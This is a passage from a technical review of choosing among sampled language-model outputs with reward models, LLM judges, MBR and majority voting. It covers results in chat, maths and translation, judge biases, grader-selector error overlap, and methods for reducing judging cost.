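The differences between languages are not consistent across experiments. MBR with the judge gained 20.8 points for Aya in Japanese on the development prompts, but only 4.0 in this experiment. Across the 14 combinations, the correlation between the two sets of gains is −0.23, and MBR's average gain fell from 8.0 to 4.3. The reward model's average gain was 6.9 on the development prompts and 6.7 here, but its gain for Aya fell from 11.6 to 5.1 while its gain for Qwen3 rose from 2.3 to 8.3. Choosing a selector for each language based on 250 prompts therefore mostly fits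 noise.

The paper presents the newer figures as test results, but the chat figures may come from a second development set. Every chat gain is a multiple of 0.4 points, which fits the 250 prompts per language in that set and not the 498 in the test set.

Khairi and colleagues also compared the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In pools that used min-p, Aya's selected answers had beaten its own greedy outputs by 14 to 20 points. Against Gemini, selection raised Aya's win rate by only 3 to 8 points, from 21% in English and 26% in the other languages. Much of the difference arises because the first result is wins minus losses, while the second is a change in win rate. A 16-point lead over the greedy output means 58 wins and 42 losses per 100 comparisons, which is a win rate only 8 points above an even split.

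The judge doesn't have to be larger than the generating model. When Command A selected from its own answers with CHOPS, it gained 6.0 points in English and 10.7 in the other languages. Selecting with the reward model instead gained 1.6 and 7.5 points on the same task.

The gains from MBR also depend on the type of question. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the AlpacaEval prompts into ten categories, then compared MBR with greedy decoding in each, averaging over their five Llama models. MBR with Prometheus helped in most categories, including coding and mathematical reasoning, but the gains were largest in writing tasks, such as technical and creative writing. Wu and colleagues suggest that a pool contains fewer good answers when an answer has to be correct, and that the judge may struggle with hard reasoning. The grader, GPT-4o, may also have missed some real improvements in the reasoning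 categories, because it compared each answer with one by GPT-4 and had no checked solution.

### School mathematics

Every selector improved Aya's mathematics scores in every language. The reward model did best, adding 10 to 14 points, while the three methods that used Command A added 5 to 12. The standard errors of the selected scores are 1.9 to 2.9 points, so the reward model's gains are much larger than chance would explain.

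Qwen3 already solved 95.7% of the English problems with greedy decoding, so there was little room for improvement. All three methods that used Command A scored slightly lower, by at most 0.9 points, or about two problems out of 250. In the other languages, where greedy decoding solved 84.5%, all four selection methods improved on greedy decoding.

Min-p increased the gains in chat but reduced most of the gains here. The reward model's gain for Aya fell from 13.2 to 7.8 points in English and from 12.2 to 9.6 in the other languages, measured against the same greedy scores. Variety in the pool probably matters more here than a higher average, because only one solution has to be correct if the selector can recognise it.

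The English row for Aya in the development results looks wrong, probably because the greedy baseline was too low. All four selectors in that table raised Aya's English accuracy by 14 to 18 points, but Khairi and colleagues report a HOPE of 11.9% for English mathematics, which means that even oracle selection could add at most 11.9 points. One of the four selectors just returned the most probable candidate, and it gained at most 2.2 points in any other language.

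The paper doesn't compare these selectors with majority voting, the obvious rival for questions that have a single number as the answer.

### Translation

In translation, selecting with the reward model beat greedy decoding for both models in all six languages, by 0.9 to 3.9 XCOMET points. CHOPS also beat greedy decoding every time, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. MBR with the judge made almost no difference for Aya and did worse than greedy decoding in five of six languages for Qwen3. On the development sentences, it had improved Qwen3's scores in all six languages, so it doesn't reliably help or hurt.

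X-MBR lost in all six languages for Aya, by up to 3.6 points, and in four of six for Qwen3. This may be because the method asks the model to respond to the same prompt in English. When the prompt asks for a translation from English into German, an English response is likely to be little more than the source sentence, so the judge would compare German candidates with a reference that isn't a translation.

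In a separate experiment with min-p, X-MBR gained 0.2 points for Aya and 0.9 for Qwen3. Aya's greedy score was 71.9 in that experiment and 82.9 here, so something besides min-p must have changed, and the gains don't show that min-p fixes the problem.

The paper marks which translation results are statistically significant but gives no standard errors. The marks are hard to interpret because, for Qwen3, the paper treats a gain of 0.09 points as significant but not one of 1.69 points.

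MBR can work better in translation with a different utility, such as COMET in the experiment by Soetedjo and colleagues, although using the same metric to select and evaluate translations makes the result look better than it is. Five translations of one sentence are often very similar, and an LLM judge that gives whole-number scores may not distinguish them.

### Judges against majority voting

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) applied several selectors to the same stored pools of four answers, one from each of four differently trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off. In a second, smaller test on HotpotQA, all four answers came from one model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

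| Selector | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

The judge got five more questions right than majority voting on GSM8K and one more on the larger HotpotQA test, but three fewer on the small HotpotQA test, which had 30 questions. The paper gives great weight to the small test, where the judge was the worst selector, but a three-question difference is too small to establish that it is worse. The two larger tests are better evidence, and they show almost no difference between this judge and majority voting.

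Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, found a much larger difference, with a surprising cause. Qwen3-1.7B answered the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but each answer could be only 128 tokens long, so many stopped before reaching a conclusion. Ma and colleagues then repaired the pools with a program that had the model complete unfinished solutions and put the answers into the required form. They ran the same selectors on both versions, with these percentages of correct answers:

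| Selector | Original pools | Repaired pools |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Judge, 1.7B | 5.6 | 18.7 |
| Judge, 32B | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| Probability of each option, 8B model | 17.7 | 28.3 |
| Oracle selection | 19.2 | 45.5 |

In the original pools, the vote beat the 32B judge by ten points. Only 38 of those pools contained a correct answer that the scoring program could read. The vote returned a correct answer for 33 of the 38, and the judge for 13. Most of the difference is probably because a vote counts only readable answers, whereas a judge can choose a promising solution that never states its answer. In the repaired pools, the judge beat the vote by 3.5 points.

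The paper's headline gains of 3.0 to 16.7 points on GPQA therefore come from repairing the answers, not from using a judge. The accuracy of all these selectors is also unimpressive, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

In a new set of GPQA pools, making the model finish with a valid answer letter raised accuracy from 17.2% to 29.8%, while repairing its answers afterwards gave 23.2%. It therefore helps to check how many answers in the pool are complete before attributing low accuracy to the judge.

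On MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, repair lowered the vote's accuracy from 21.2% to 18.5% over 12,032 questions. The 32B judge's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 25.2%, but Ma and colleagues tested it on only 512 of those questions, so its scores can't be compared directly with the vote's.

### Programs and tests

Running a program can show whether it works, which is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of the code. With 250 attempts at each problem, Brown and colleagues solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

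That 56% is still an upper limit. A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, which check for a fix programmers have already made. Someone with a new bug has only the project's existing tests, and several wrong attempts may pass those.

A judge can help choose among the attempts that pass, but the JETTS programming results suggest that it is a poor replacement for running the code.

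### Long answers and research reports

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports the largest gains from bigger pools. Zhang and colleagues gave judges the marking criteria for medical and scientific questions, and the gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. This increase is close to what a judge of constant accuracy would achieve.

In the normal model that predicts recovery from the within-prompt correlation $\rho$, the expected gain over an average answer is

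$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,M_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality within a pool and $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. $M_4$ is 1.03 and $M_{40}$ is 2.16, so the measured gains imply values of $\rho\sigma$ of 7.6 and 8.0 points. The judges seem to have been just as accurate with 40 candidates as with four.

The same formula partly explains the conflict with Wu and colleagues, whose gains levelled off at around 20 candidates. Going from 20 to 30 candidates raises $M_N$ by only 9%. MBR gained 3.4 points for Llama-2-70b, and a 9% increase on that is about 0.3 points, too little to see in a noisy chart.

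Choosing among complete answers had helped in every setting, but judging unfinished answers was less reliable. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score partial answers and keep the most promising ones for the model to continue. This method did worse than a single ordinary answer in 7 of 24 settings. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science, the single answer scored 55.1, while this method scored between 40.5 and 54.8.

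For research agents, *Time to REFLECT* tests only whether judges recognise sound work, so it does not report how much selection improves on a single answer. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick the original from among several flawed copies, and their accuracy fell more when they read the full record of an agent's steps than when they read only the final report.

Judges were considerably more accurate when they scored smaller pieces. On pairs with reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 with a set of scoring criteria scored the original higher 37.1% of the time when it scored the whole record and 55.7% of the time when it scored individual steps. On final reports, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored one passage at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning errors and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports.

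The candidates in each REFLECT pool are identical except for one edited passage. In an ordinary pool, separate attempts at a research question would differ far more, which should make ties less common. But they might all contain serious errors, whereas every REFLECT pool includes an original that reviewers have checked for the errors being tested.

### Why the gains differ

For questions with a right answer, Ma and colleagues split a selector's accuracy into two probabilities:

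$$P(\text{correct choice})=P(\text{pool has a correct answer})\times P(\text{correct choice}\mid\text{pool has one})$$

Enlarging the pool makes it more likely to contain a correct answer, but can make the selector less likely to choose a correct answer when there is one. On GSM8K, keeping 16 answers instead of eight raised the share of pools with a correct answer from 63.9% to 82.5%. But the selector, a small model trained to approve or reject solutions, chose correctly in only 40.0% of those pools, down from 56.8%, so overall accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.0%. To match the overall accuracy with eight answers, the selector would have needed to choose correctly in 44% of the 16-answer pools that contained a correct answer.

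Selection can't achieve much when the candidates barely differ. In the GSM8K pools of *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, all the candidates gave the same answer to 352 of the 500 questions, so the judge had a real choice on only 148. It got seven more questions right than the first candidate did, a gain of 1.4 percentage points overall and 4.7 points on those 148. Long chat answers are almost never identical, so a judge has a choice on nearly every prompt.

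Voting and MBR are particularly vulnerable to errors that several samples share. In one of Ma and colleagues' MMLU-Pro pools, three answers were A, one was J, one was F and three were unreadable. J was correct, but the vote returned A. This was typical, since repair put a correct answer into 1,620 MMLU-Pro pools that had lacked one, and the vote returned a correct answer for only 261 (16%). When the model nearly always gets a question wrong, the correct answer will usually be in the minority, if it appears at all.

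A judge can overcome a wrong majority only if it has some way to check the answers. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* tested a rule based on this idea on HotpotQA, where the judge could consult documents. The program returned the majority answer by default. It returned the judge's choice instead only if that answer appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, the program could use a newly written answer that did.

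With the same judge and the same pools, this rule raised accuracy from 15.7% to 17.3% on the 300 questions. In the 30-question test, it raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% and never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Four of the eight answers that replaced the majority's were newly written, so not all of this gain came from better selection. Matching text is also a crude check, because it rejects correct paraphrases and can accept a wrong answer that appears in the documents.

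A judge's ability to check answers may also explain why studies disagree about whether judges beat majority voting. Guan and Du's aspect knockout clearly beat majority voting on the AIME problems, while the older judges in JETTS didn't reliably beat it on GSM8K and MATH. GPT-5-mini, which judged the knockout, is much better at finding mistakes in a solution than those judges were. But the AIME problems were also harder, so the majority was wrong on more of them, and we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the better judge and how much from the harder problems.

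## Judge biases and the problem of grading with a similar judge

A judge that can't fully check an answer will overrate some candidates and underrate others. These mistakes don't cancel out in selection, because the program returns the candidate with the highest score, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the judge overrated it. A larger pool contains more good answers, but it also gives the judge more chances to overrate a bad one.

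### How selection magnifies a bias

Suppose the judge's score is $s=q+e$, where true quality $q$ and the judge's error $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is $\sqrt2\,M_N$, where $M_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Quality and error each contribute half of that expected score. The probability that the judge has overrated the winner is $N/(N+1)$.

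Suppose also that some of the error comes from length, because the judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 extra words. If length is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 100 words, it accounts for only 9% of the variance in the judge's errors.

| Average for the winner | N = 5 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 1.64 | 3.18 |
| True quality | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| Judge's error | 0.82 | 1.59 |
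| Chance that the judge overrated it | 83% | 98% |
| Extra length | 25 words | 48 words |

A judge bias too weak to notice in single scores still makes the system's answers longer on average, and this increase in length nearly doubles when the number of candidates rises from 5 to 50. True quality still rises in this example because large scoring errors are as rare as excellent answers.

The result changes if the judge consistently overrates some bad answers. Suppose 2% of answers are fluent but badly wrong, with a true quality of −3, and the judge always ranks such an answer first. A pool of five contains at least one 10% of the time, and a pool of 50 does 64% of the time. The average quality of the returned answer is then 0.46 with five candidates and −1.33 with 50, compared with −0.06 for a single random answer. Five is the best pool size in this example, and by 20 candidates the returned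 answer is worse on average than a random one.

Khairi and colleagues cite two papers on the limits of imperfect selectors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, consider a model that keeps trying until a solution passes a test. If some wrong solutions pass, further attempts can't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 50% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The test approves every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per question, 77% of approved solutions are correct. With unlimited attempts, the model eventually returns a solution to every question, but only 50% are correct, because 91% of the approved solutions to hard questions are wrong. If each correct solution returned gains a point and each wrong one loses a point, a limit of three attempts gives the highest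 expected score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can be optimal when N is well chosen, but only under strict conditions on how likely the language model is to produce good answers. When N is too large, the selector picks answers that the reward model overrates.

### Length, position and style

Wu and colleagues tested an extreme length bias by always returning the longest of 30 candidates. This scored 3.5 points below greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, but only 0.04 points out of ten below it on MT-Bench, which does not. On MT-Bench, it even beat greedy decoding for two of the five models. MBR with SFR-Embedder also scored below greedy decoding on AlpacaEval but 0.03 points above it on MT-Bench, and Wu and colleagues suggest that its longer answers may explain the difference.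 A grader that favours long answers can hide the harm done by a selector with the same bias, although AlpacaEval's length correction may account for part of the 3.5-point loss. Comparing the average length of the selected answers with that of the whole pool shows whether a judge has this bias.

Position bias varies widely between judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, swapping the order of two English–Chinese translations changed the judge's verdict about 13% of the time for Gemini-3.5-Flash, 17% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and 48% to 51% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Having the judge reason first raised the rate for GPT-4o mini from 31% to 54%.

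Shuffling the answers turns position bias into noise because position, unlike length, is not a property of the answer. Judging each pair in both orders works better because contradictory verdicts cancel. With both orders counted, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the less consistent judge, chose among eight translations and picked the one that people rated best 21% of the time in Chinese. That was about as often as Gemini-3.5-Flash (18% to 20%), and random choice would get 12.5%. In Russian, Gemini-2.5-Flash did somewhat worse than Gemini-3.5-Flash, at 32% compared with 36% to 37%.

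Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce a judge's bias towards a certain style. Landesberg cites evidence that comparing answers side by side can strengthen some biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

Fluent writing can hide mistakes. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example of translation from Chinese. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. MBR with MetricX, a neural metric trained to predict translation errors, chose a fluent English translation that said the item was not in stock. Across the Chinese user reviews in their human evaluation, the penalty for fluency errors fell from 0.51 with greedy decoding to 0.22 with MetricX selection, but the penalty for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36.

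### Self-preference and the Command A test

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that LLM judges prefer their own output to equally good output from other models. When all the candidates come from one model, as in ordinary best-of-N, a fixed bonus for that model's text raises every score equally and doesn't change the winner. A preference for text the judge finds more probable could still change it, since the candidates differ in probability.

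A judge's bonus for its own outputs does matter when the pool mixes candidates from different models. UvA-MT's WMT26 entry generated translations with Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4, then used Gemini-3.5-Flash to choose between the best candidates from each. Any preference for its own translations would affect that final choice.

Scores from the 2025 WMT evaluation allow a rough check for self-preference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, and both models were also contestants. For English–Czech, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 1.8 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Command A scored them 0.4 points above. For English–Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 0.4 points below Gemini's, and Command A scored them 1.1 below. Relative to Gemini, GPT-4.1 therefore rated itself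 lower than Command A did for Czech and slightly higher for Egyptian Arabic. These results show no consistent self-preference, but two language pairs are too few to rule it out.

When Khairi and colleagues had Command A select from its own answers, they also tested X-MBR. The table shows the gains over greedy decoding, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Selector | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
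| Reward model | +1.6 | +7.5 |
| CHOPS (one-pass selection) | +6.0 | +10.7 |
| X-MBR (cross-lingual MBR) | +7.6 | +10.4 |

The test shows that a model can improve on its greedy output by judging its own answers, at least in languages other than English. The English gains could be due to chance if the standard errors are similar to those for the smaller models, which are about 6 points per language.

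This comparison doesn't measure self-preference. Command A wrote every candidate and the baseline, so a general preference for its own text couldn't favor one answer over another, and the grader came from another company. A proper test would mix Command A's answers with answers from other models that people rate as equally good, then count how often Command A picks its own.

### Why a similar grader exaggerates the gain

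A biased selector does no harm to the measured result if the grader has the same bias. Suppose the grader's score also equals true quality plus an error with standard deviation 1, and its errors have correlation $c$ with the selector's. The gain that the grader reports is then, on average,

$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt2}\,M_N$$

With five candidates, the true gain is 0.82. An independent grader ($c=0$) measures a gain of 0.82 on average, even if its individual scores are noisy. A grader that half shares the judge's errors ($c=0.5$) measures 1.23, and one that makes exactly the same errors as the judge measures 1.64, twice the true gain.

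This matters for the chat results of Khairi and colleagues, which GPT-4o graded. Their reward model was trained partly on GPT-4o's judgements of how much better one answer was than another, and they describe it as trained to score in line with GPT-4o. They chose Command A as the judge because it was about as accurate as GPT-4o on a multilingual benchmark of preferences. Equally accurate judges can make different mistakes, and nobody has measured how many Command A and GPT-4o share, so the size of any exaggeration is unknown. Khairi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on the selector agreeing with the final measure.

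### What human ratings showed in translation

Machine translation provides the best evidence of this problem because researchers have compared selected translations with human ratings on a large scale. Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected with many different metrics. Every reference-based metric gave its highest score to the translations that MBR had chosen with that same metric. These are the averages over 14 language pairs when MetricX made the choice:

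| Grading metric | Greedy output | Selected with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |

XCOMET and CometKiwi, which are also neural metrics, also showed the improvement, but human ratings generally did not. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs, and selection with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. Raters also found translations chosen with MetricX-QE, a version that needs no reference, worse overall than those from greedy decoding, even though six neural metrics scored them higher. Grading with a different metric is therefore not enough if the two metrics make similar mistakes.

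Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected with one metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest those gains came mostly from better fluency, which newer models already achieve with greedy decoding. Their own study used only one rater per translation, so its individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

The WMT25 organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that select translations with MBR or with metrics that need no reference. To limit this bias, they averaged the scores of two LLM judges, two trained metrics that use references and one that doesn't. But some entrants had already used the organisers' LLM-judge method as a reward model.

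Human evaluation then replaced the automatic ranking for the systems it covered. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. It was considerably worse than the top systems in the human ratings, where Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 pairs. In English–Czech, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, by 0.1 and 2.1 points. This disagreement was a warning, but averaging the five scores hid it. The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems the human raters saw, so it could still exclude a good system with poor metric scores.

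In 2026, ten WMT language pairs had no human reference translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built pseudo-references by choosing among translations from seven models. The first selector, which combined the rankings of two metrics, chose a translation in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. For Kazakh, it did so for 54 of 198 documents, nearly always choosing Russian. A further MBR-style step left about 74 wrong-language choices overall, because several candidates in the same wrong language raised one another's scores.

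The final selector relied mainly on MetricX and subtracted a penalty when a language-identification program detected the wrong language. No selected document failed that check. Human raters still scored the selected translations from a frontier model within two points out of 100 of the strongest WMT systems, while those from a specialised open translation model were 14 to 17 points worse.

On texts that also had a human translation, the pseudo-references still reproduced the human raters' ranking of 30 systems about as well as the human references did. But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, ranked first by chrF against them and only eighth with human raters. Scoring can therefore favor a system's own text even without a judge.

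### Remedies

The most direct protection is to use a grader whose errors differ from the selector's. A different model brand may still share those errors, as the metrics in the Kovacs experiment show. Automatic tests, checked answers and human ratings are better choices. For chat, people can compare selected and greedy answers without knowing which is which. Human ratings are also noisy. In WMT25, the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs.

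Human ratings directly support using several judges to select. Kovacs and colleagues had each of several metrics rank the 128 translations and returned the one with the best average rank. The best combination of metrics made significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding and was the best method in five of six language pairs. But the judges need to be both competent and different from one another. When Kanojia and colleagues tested metrics against the WMT25 human ratings, a weighted mix of three metrics was slightly worse at ranking systems than MetricX alone, and the two weaker metrics were related to each other. A separate check catches known failures, such as output in the wrong language, more reliably than another judge does.

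Limiting N reduces the chance of finding an answer that exploits the judge. The right limit depends on the judge and can be found by increasing N while an independent grader scores the selected answers. If the judge's scores keep rising but the independent grader's scores level off or fall, N is too large.

Regularised selection allows a large pool but limits how far the judge can change the model's own distribution. Huang and colleagues propose giving each answer the probability

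$$\pi(y)=p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{s(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability of the answer, $s(y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the model's ordinary answers. The program draws samples and accepts or rejects each at random, with better chances for higher scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, unlike best-of-N, this method doesn't get worse as N grows.

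A simpler rule, returning a random answer from the top-scoring quarter of a very large pool, shows why. Under this rule, no answer can become more than four times as likely as it was under the model. In the earlier example, the 2% of badly wrong answers that the judge always ranks first would make up 8% of the output, and average quality would be 0.61, compared with −1.33 for best-of-50. But if the judge had no such blind spot, average quality would be 0.90 under this rule and 1.59 under best-of-50.

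## Reducing the cost of selection

Judging a pool of answers can take far more compute than generating it. In MBR, the number of judge calls grows with the square of the pool size, and every call includes two whole answers.

### Calls and tokens

Skipping self-comparisons reduces MBR calls from N² to N(N−1). Khairi and colleagues include self-comparisons in their count of N(N+M) calls for MBR with M extra pseudo-references.

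The table estimates token use if the instructions and the user's question total 400 tokens, each answer has 500, and the judge writes 100 per call.

| Method | Calls, N = 5 | Tokens read | Tokens written | Calls, N = 30 | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 2,900 | 100 | 1 | 15,400 | 100 |
| Independent scores | 5 | 4,500 | 500 | 30 | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| MBR | 20 | 28,000 | 2,000 | 870 | 1,218,000 | 87,000 |
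| MBR, three extra pseudo-references | 40 | 56,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 1,386,000 | 99,000 |

Generating 30 candidates takes only 15,000 output tokens, so under MBR the judge writes almost six times as much as the model it is judging. Many servers can reuse the computation for a prefix shared by several prompts. If every prompt starts with the instructions, the question and the candidate, the judge processes about 450,000 new input tokens for MBR with 30 candidates, instead of 1.2 million.

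Landesberg recorded real token counts in the small round-robin test with four candidates. The round robin made 1.5 times as many calls as independent scoring but used 2.4 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 40 took ten times as much generation and scoring but made the gain only 2.2 times as large. With MBR, the same increase would raise the number of judge calls from 12 to 1,560.

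### Spending the budget on a stronger model or more reasoning

The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a large judge can account for most of the computation. Khairi and colleagues used Command A to judge answers from two small models, and it is about 14 times their size. With the lengths assumed above, having Command A read five answers in one prompt takes about 17 times as much computation as generating them, and MBR takes about 170 times as much. Command A could write its own answer with about a sixth of the computation needed for the one-prompt judgement. Answering directly would still be cheaper if each token it wrote cost four times as much as each token it read.

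A small judge would avoid this problem, but Khairi and colleagues found in early tests that they needed a large one to improve on the generating model. They suggest training a smaller judge to imitate the large one.

Wu and colleagues used a small 7B judge. In their results, Llama-2-13b with MBR did slightly better than Llama-2-70b with greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, but worse on MT-Bench, where it scored 6.26 and the larger model scored 6.50. With the same assumed lengths, MBR on the 13B model needs more than 200 times the computation of one greedy answer from the 70B model. Its main advantage is that the 13B model and the judge need much less memory than the 70B model.

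A single model could also use the extra tokens to work for longer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate attempts at a problem with attempts made one after another. The separate attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. Applying the same majority vote or best-of-N rule to the sequential attempts narrowed the gap but did not close it. This favours sampling a pool over extending one line of work, but the selectors in that study were votes and program tests, which use much less compute than an LLM judge and are often more reliable.

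### Cheaper judgements

Dropping the judge's explanation saves most of the written tokens. Landesberg's judge wrote 6 tokens when asked only for a score and 287 when told to think step by step. Its accuracy was 39% without the reasoning and 35% with it. That is a difference of about 12 prompts out of 300, too few to show that reasoning hurt, but there was no sign that it improved accuracy. At 6 tokens per call, the 87,000 written tokens in the table would fall to about 5,200.

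Using a cheaper judge lowers the cost of every call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a small model called Decider on seven sets of grading tasks, where LLM judges cost 28 to 530 times as much. Grading 360 pairs from HelpSteer2 with Decider cost about half a cent. In 14 of 27 paired comparisons, Decider's results did not differ significantly from an LLM judge's. But the paper reports that the two kinds of judge tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so adding Decider to a panel of LLM judges might not correct many of the panel's mistakes.

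A program can also choose which comparisons to run. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrects a cheap judge's bias statistically and concentrates its comparisons on finding the top few items. With this method, GPT-4o mini found 89% of the top items for about $0.014. GPT-5.1 needed about $0.28 to find 93% and $0.42 to find them all. Each comparison used about 293 tokens, a fifth of the length assumed in the table, so selection among long answers would cost more with either judge.

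*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes repeating judgements for the answers whose scores vary most. It aims to limit the largest error in any answer's score, but selection needs accurate scores only for the candidates that might win.

Landesberg's adaptive resampling follows that principle. The judge scores each of four candidates once on a scale from 0 to 1. If the leader is at least 0.10 ahead, the program stops. Otherwise, the judge rescores the top two until the gap is large enough or each has three scores. Landesberg simulated the rule on 500 prompts:

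| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score per candidate | 4.0 | 48.4% |
| Adaptive resampling | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Five scores per candidate | 20.0 | 51.4% |

Adaptive resampling achieved 87% of the improvement from 48.4% to 51.4% with 23% of the extra calls. The rule allows at most eight calls and used 7.7 on average, so it rarely stopped early. Nearly all the reduction in calls came from rescoring only two candidates. The full improvement amounts to 15 prompts, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

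### Approximating the MBR table

The simplest way to reduce the number of judge calls in MBR is to use fewer candidates. Going from 30 candidates to 12 cuts the calls from 870 to 132. This method also has the best evidence for LLM judges, since Wu and colleagues found large gains with just over ten candidates.

Another option is to keep all the candidates and compare them with fewer pseudo-references. Thirty candidates and five pseudo-references need about 150 calls. In translation, using fewer pseudo-references worked well with COMET as the utility and badly with BLEU. With an LLM judge, Khairi and colleagues tested only an increase, from five pseudo-references to eight.

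*Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) removes weak candidates early. The method first scores every candidate against a few pseudo-references, 8 for COMET and 16 for the word-overlap metric chrF++. It then resamples those pseudo-references 500 times, with replacement, and counts how often each candidate scores at least as well as the current leader. It drops candidates that do so in at most 1% of the resamples, doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats the process.

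On German–English translation with COMET, pruning cut the utility calls per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831 and left the average score at 78.37. When the two methods chose different translations, bilingual readers preferred standard MBR's in 48 cases and pruning's in 42, with 35 ties. The total time for 100 sentences fell only from 398 to 211 seconds, because generating and encoding the texts took most of the remaining time. An LLM judge spends a much larger share of the time on comparisons, so pruning could save proportionally more time.

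For example, a judge could score 30 candidates against four pseudo-references each, score the best ten against eight more, and score the best three against the remaining 17. That takes 251 calls, instead of the 870 needed to score every candidate against all 29. Whole-number scores will often leave candidates tied after four comparisons, so the program should keep all those tied at the cutoff.

Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, instead score a random selection of cells and estimate the rest. They give each candidate $i$ a short list of numbers $x_i$ and each pseudo-reference $j$ a list $y_j$, and choose these lists to minimise

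$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{scored}}\left(m_{ij}-x_i^\top y_j\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert y_j\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is a measured score, and $\lambda$ penalizes extreme values. The program solves for one set of lists while holding the other fixed, then switches, and repeats this several times. It then fills each empty cell with the product $x_i^\top y_j$.

The method needs the table to follow a few simple patterns. Trabelsi and colleagues found that the second-strongest pattern was only about 5% as strong as the first. However, a table in which every score was 0.73 would have a first pattern almost exactly as strong as the one they measured with MetricX. The dominant pattern may therefore be mostly the average score, which doesn't help to choose between candidates.

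The translation results are better evidence. For English–German with 128 candidates, each approximation used 1,024 of the 16,384 scores. MetricX was the selection metric, and higher is better for both metrics here.

| Method | COMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 83.52 | 77.01 |
| Estimated table | 83.63 | 76.50 |
| Smaller pool of 32 | 83.52 | 76.43 |
| 128 candidates, 8 pseudo-references | 82.90 | 75.99 |

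The smaller pool matched the full table on COMET without any estimation, and it would also have avoided generating 96 translations. Professional translators rated the estimated table somewhat better than the smaller pool, though on only 65 passages. The average error penalties were 1.17 for the full table, 1.37 for the estimated table and 1.57 for the smaller pool.

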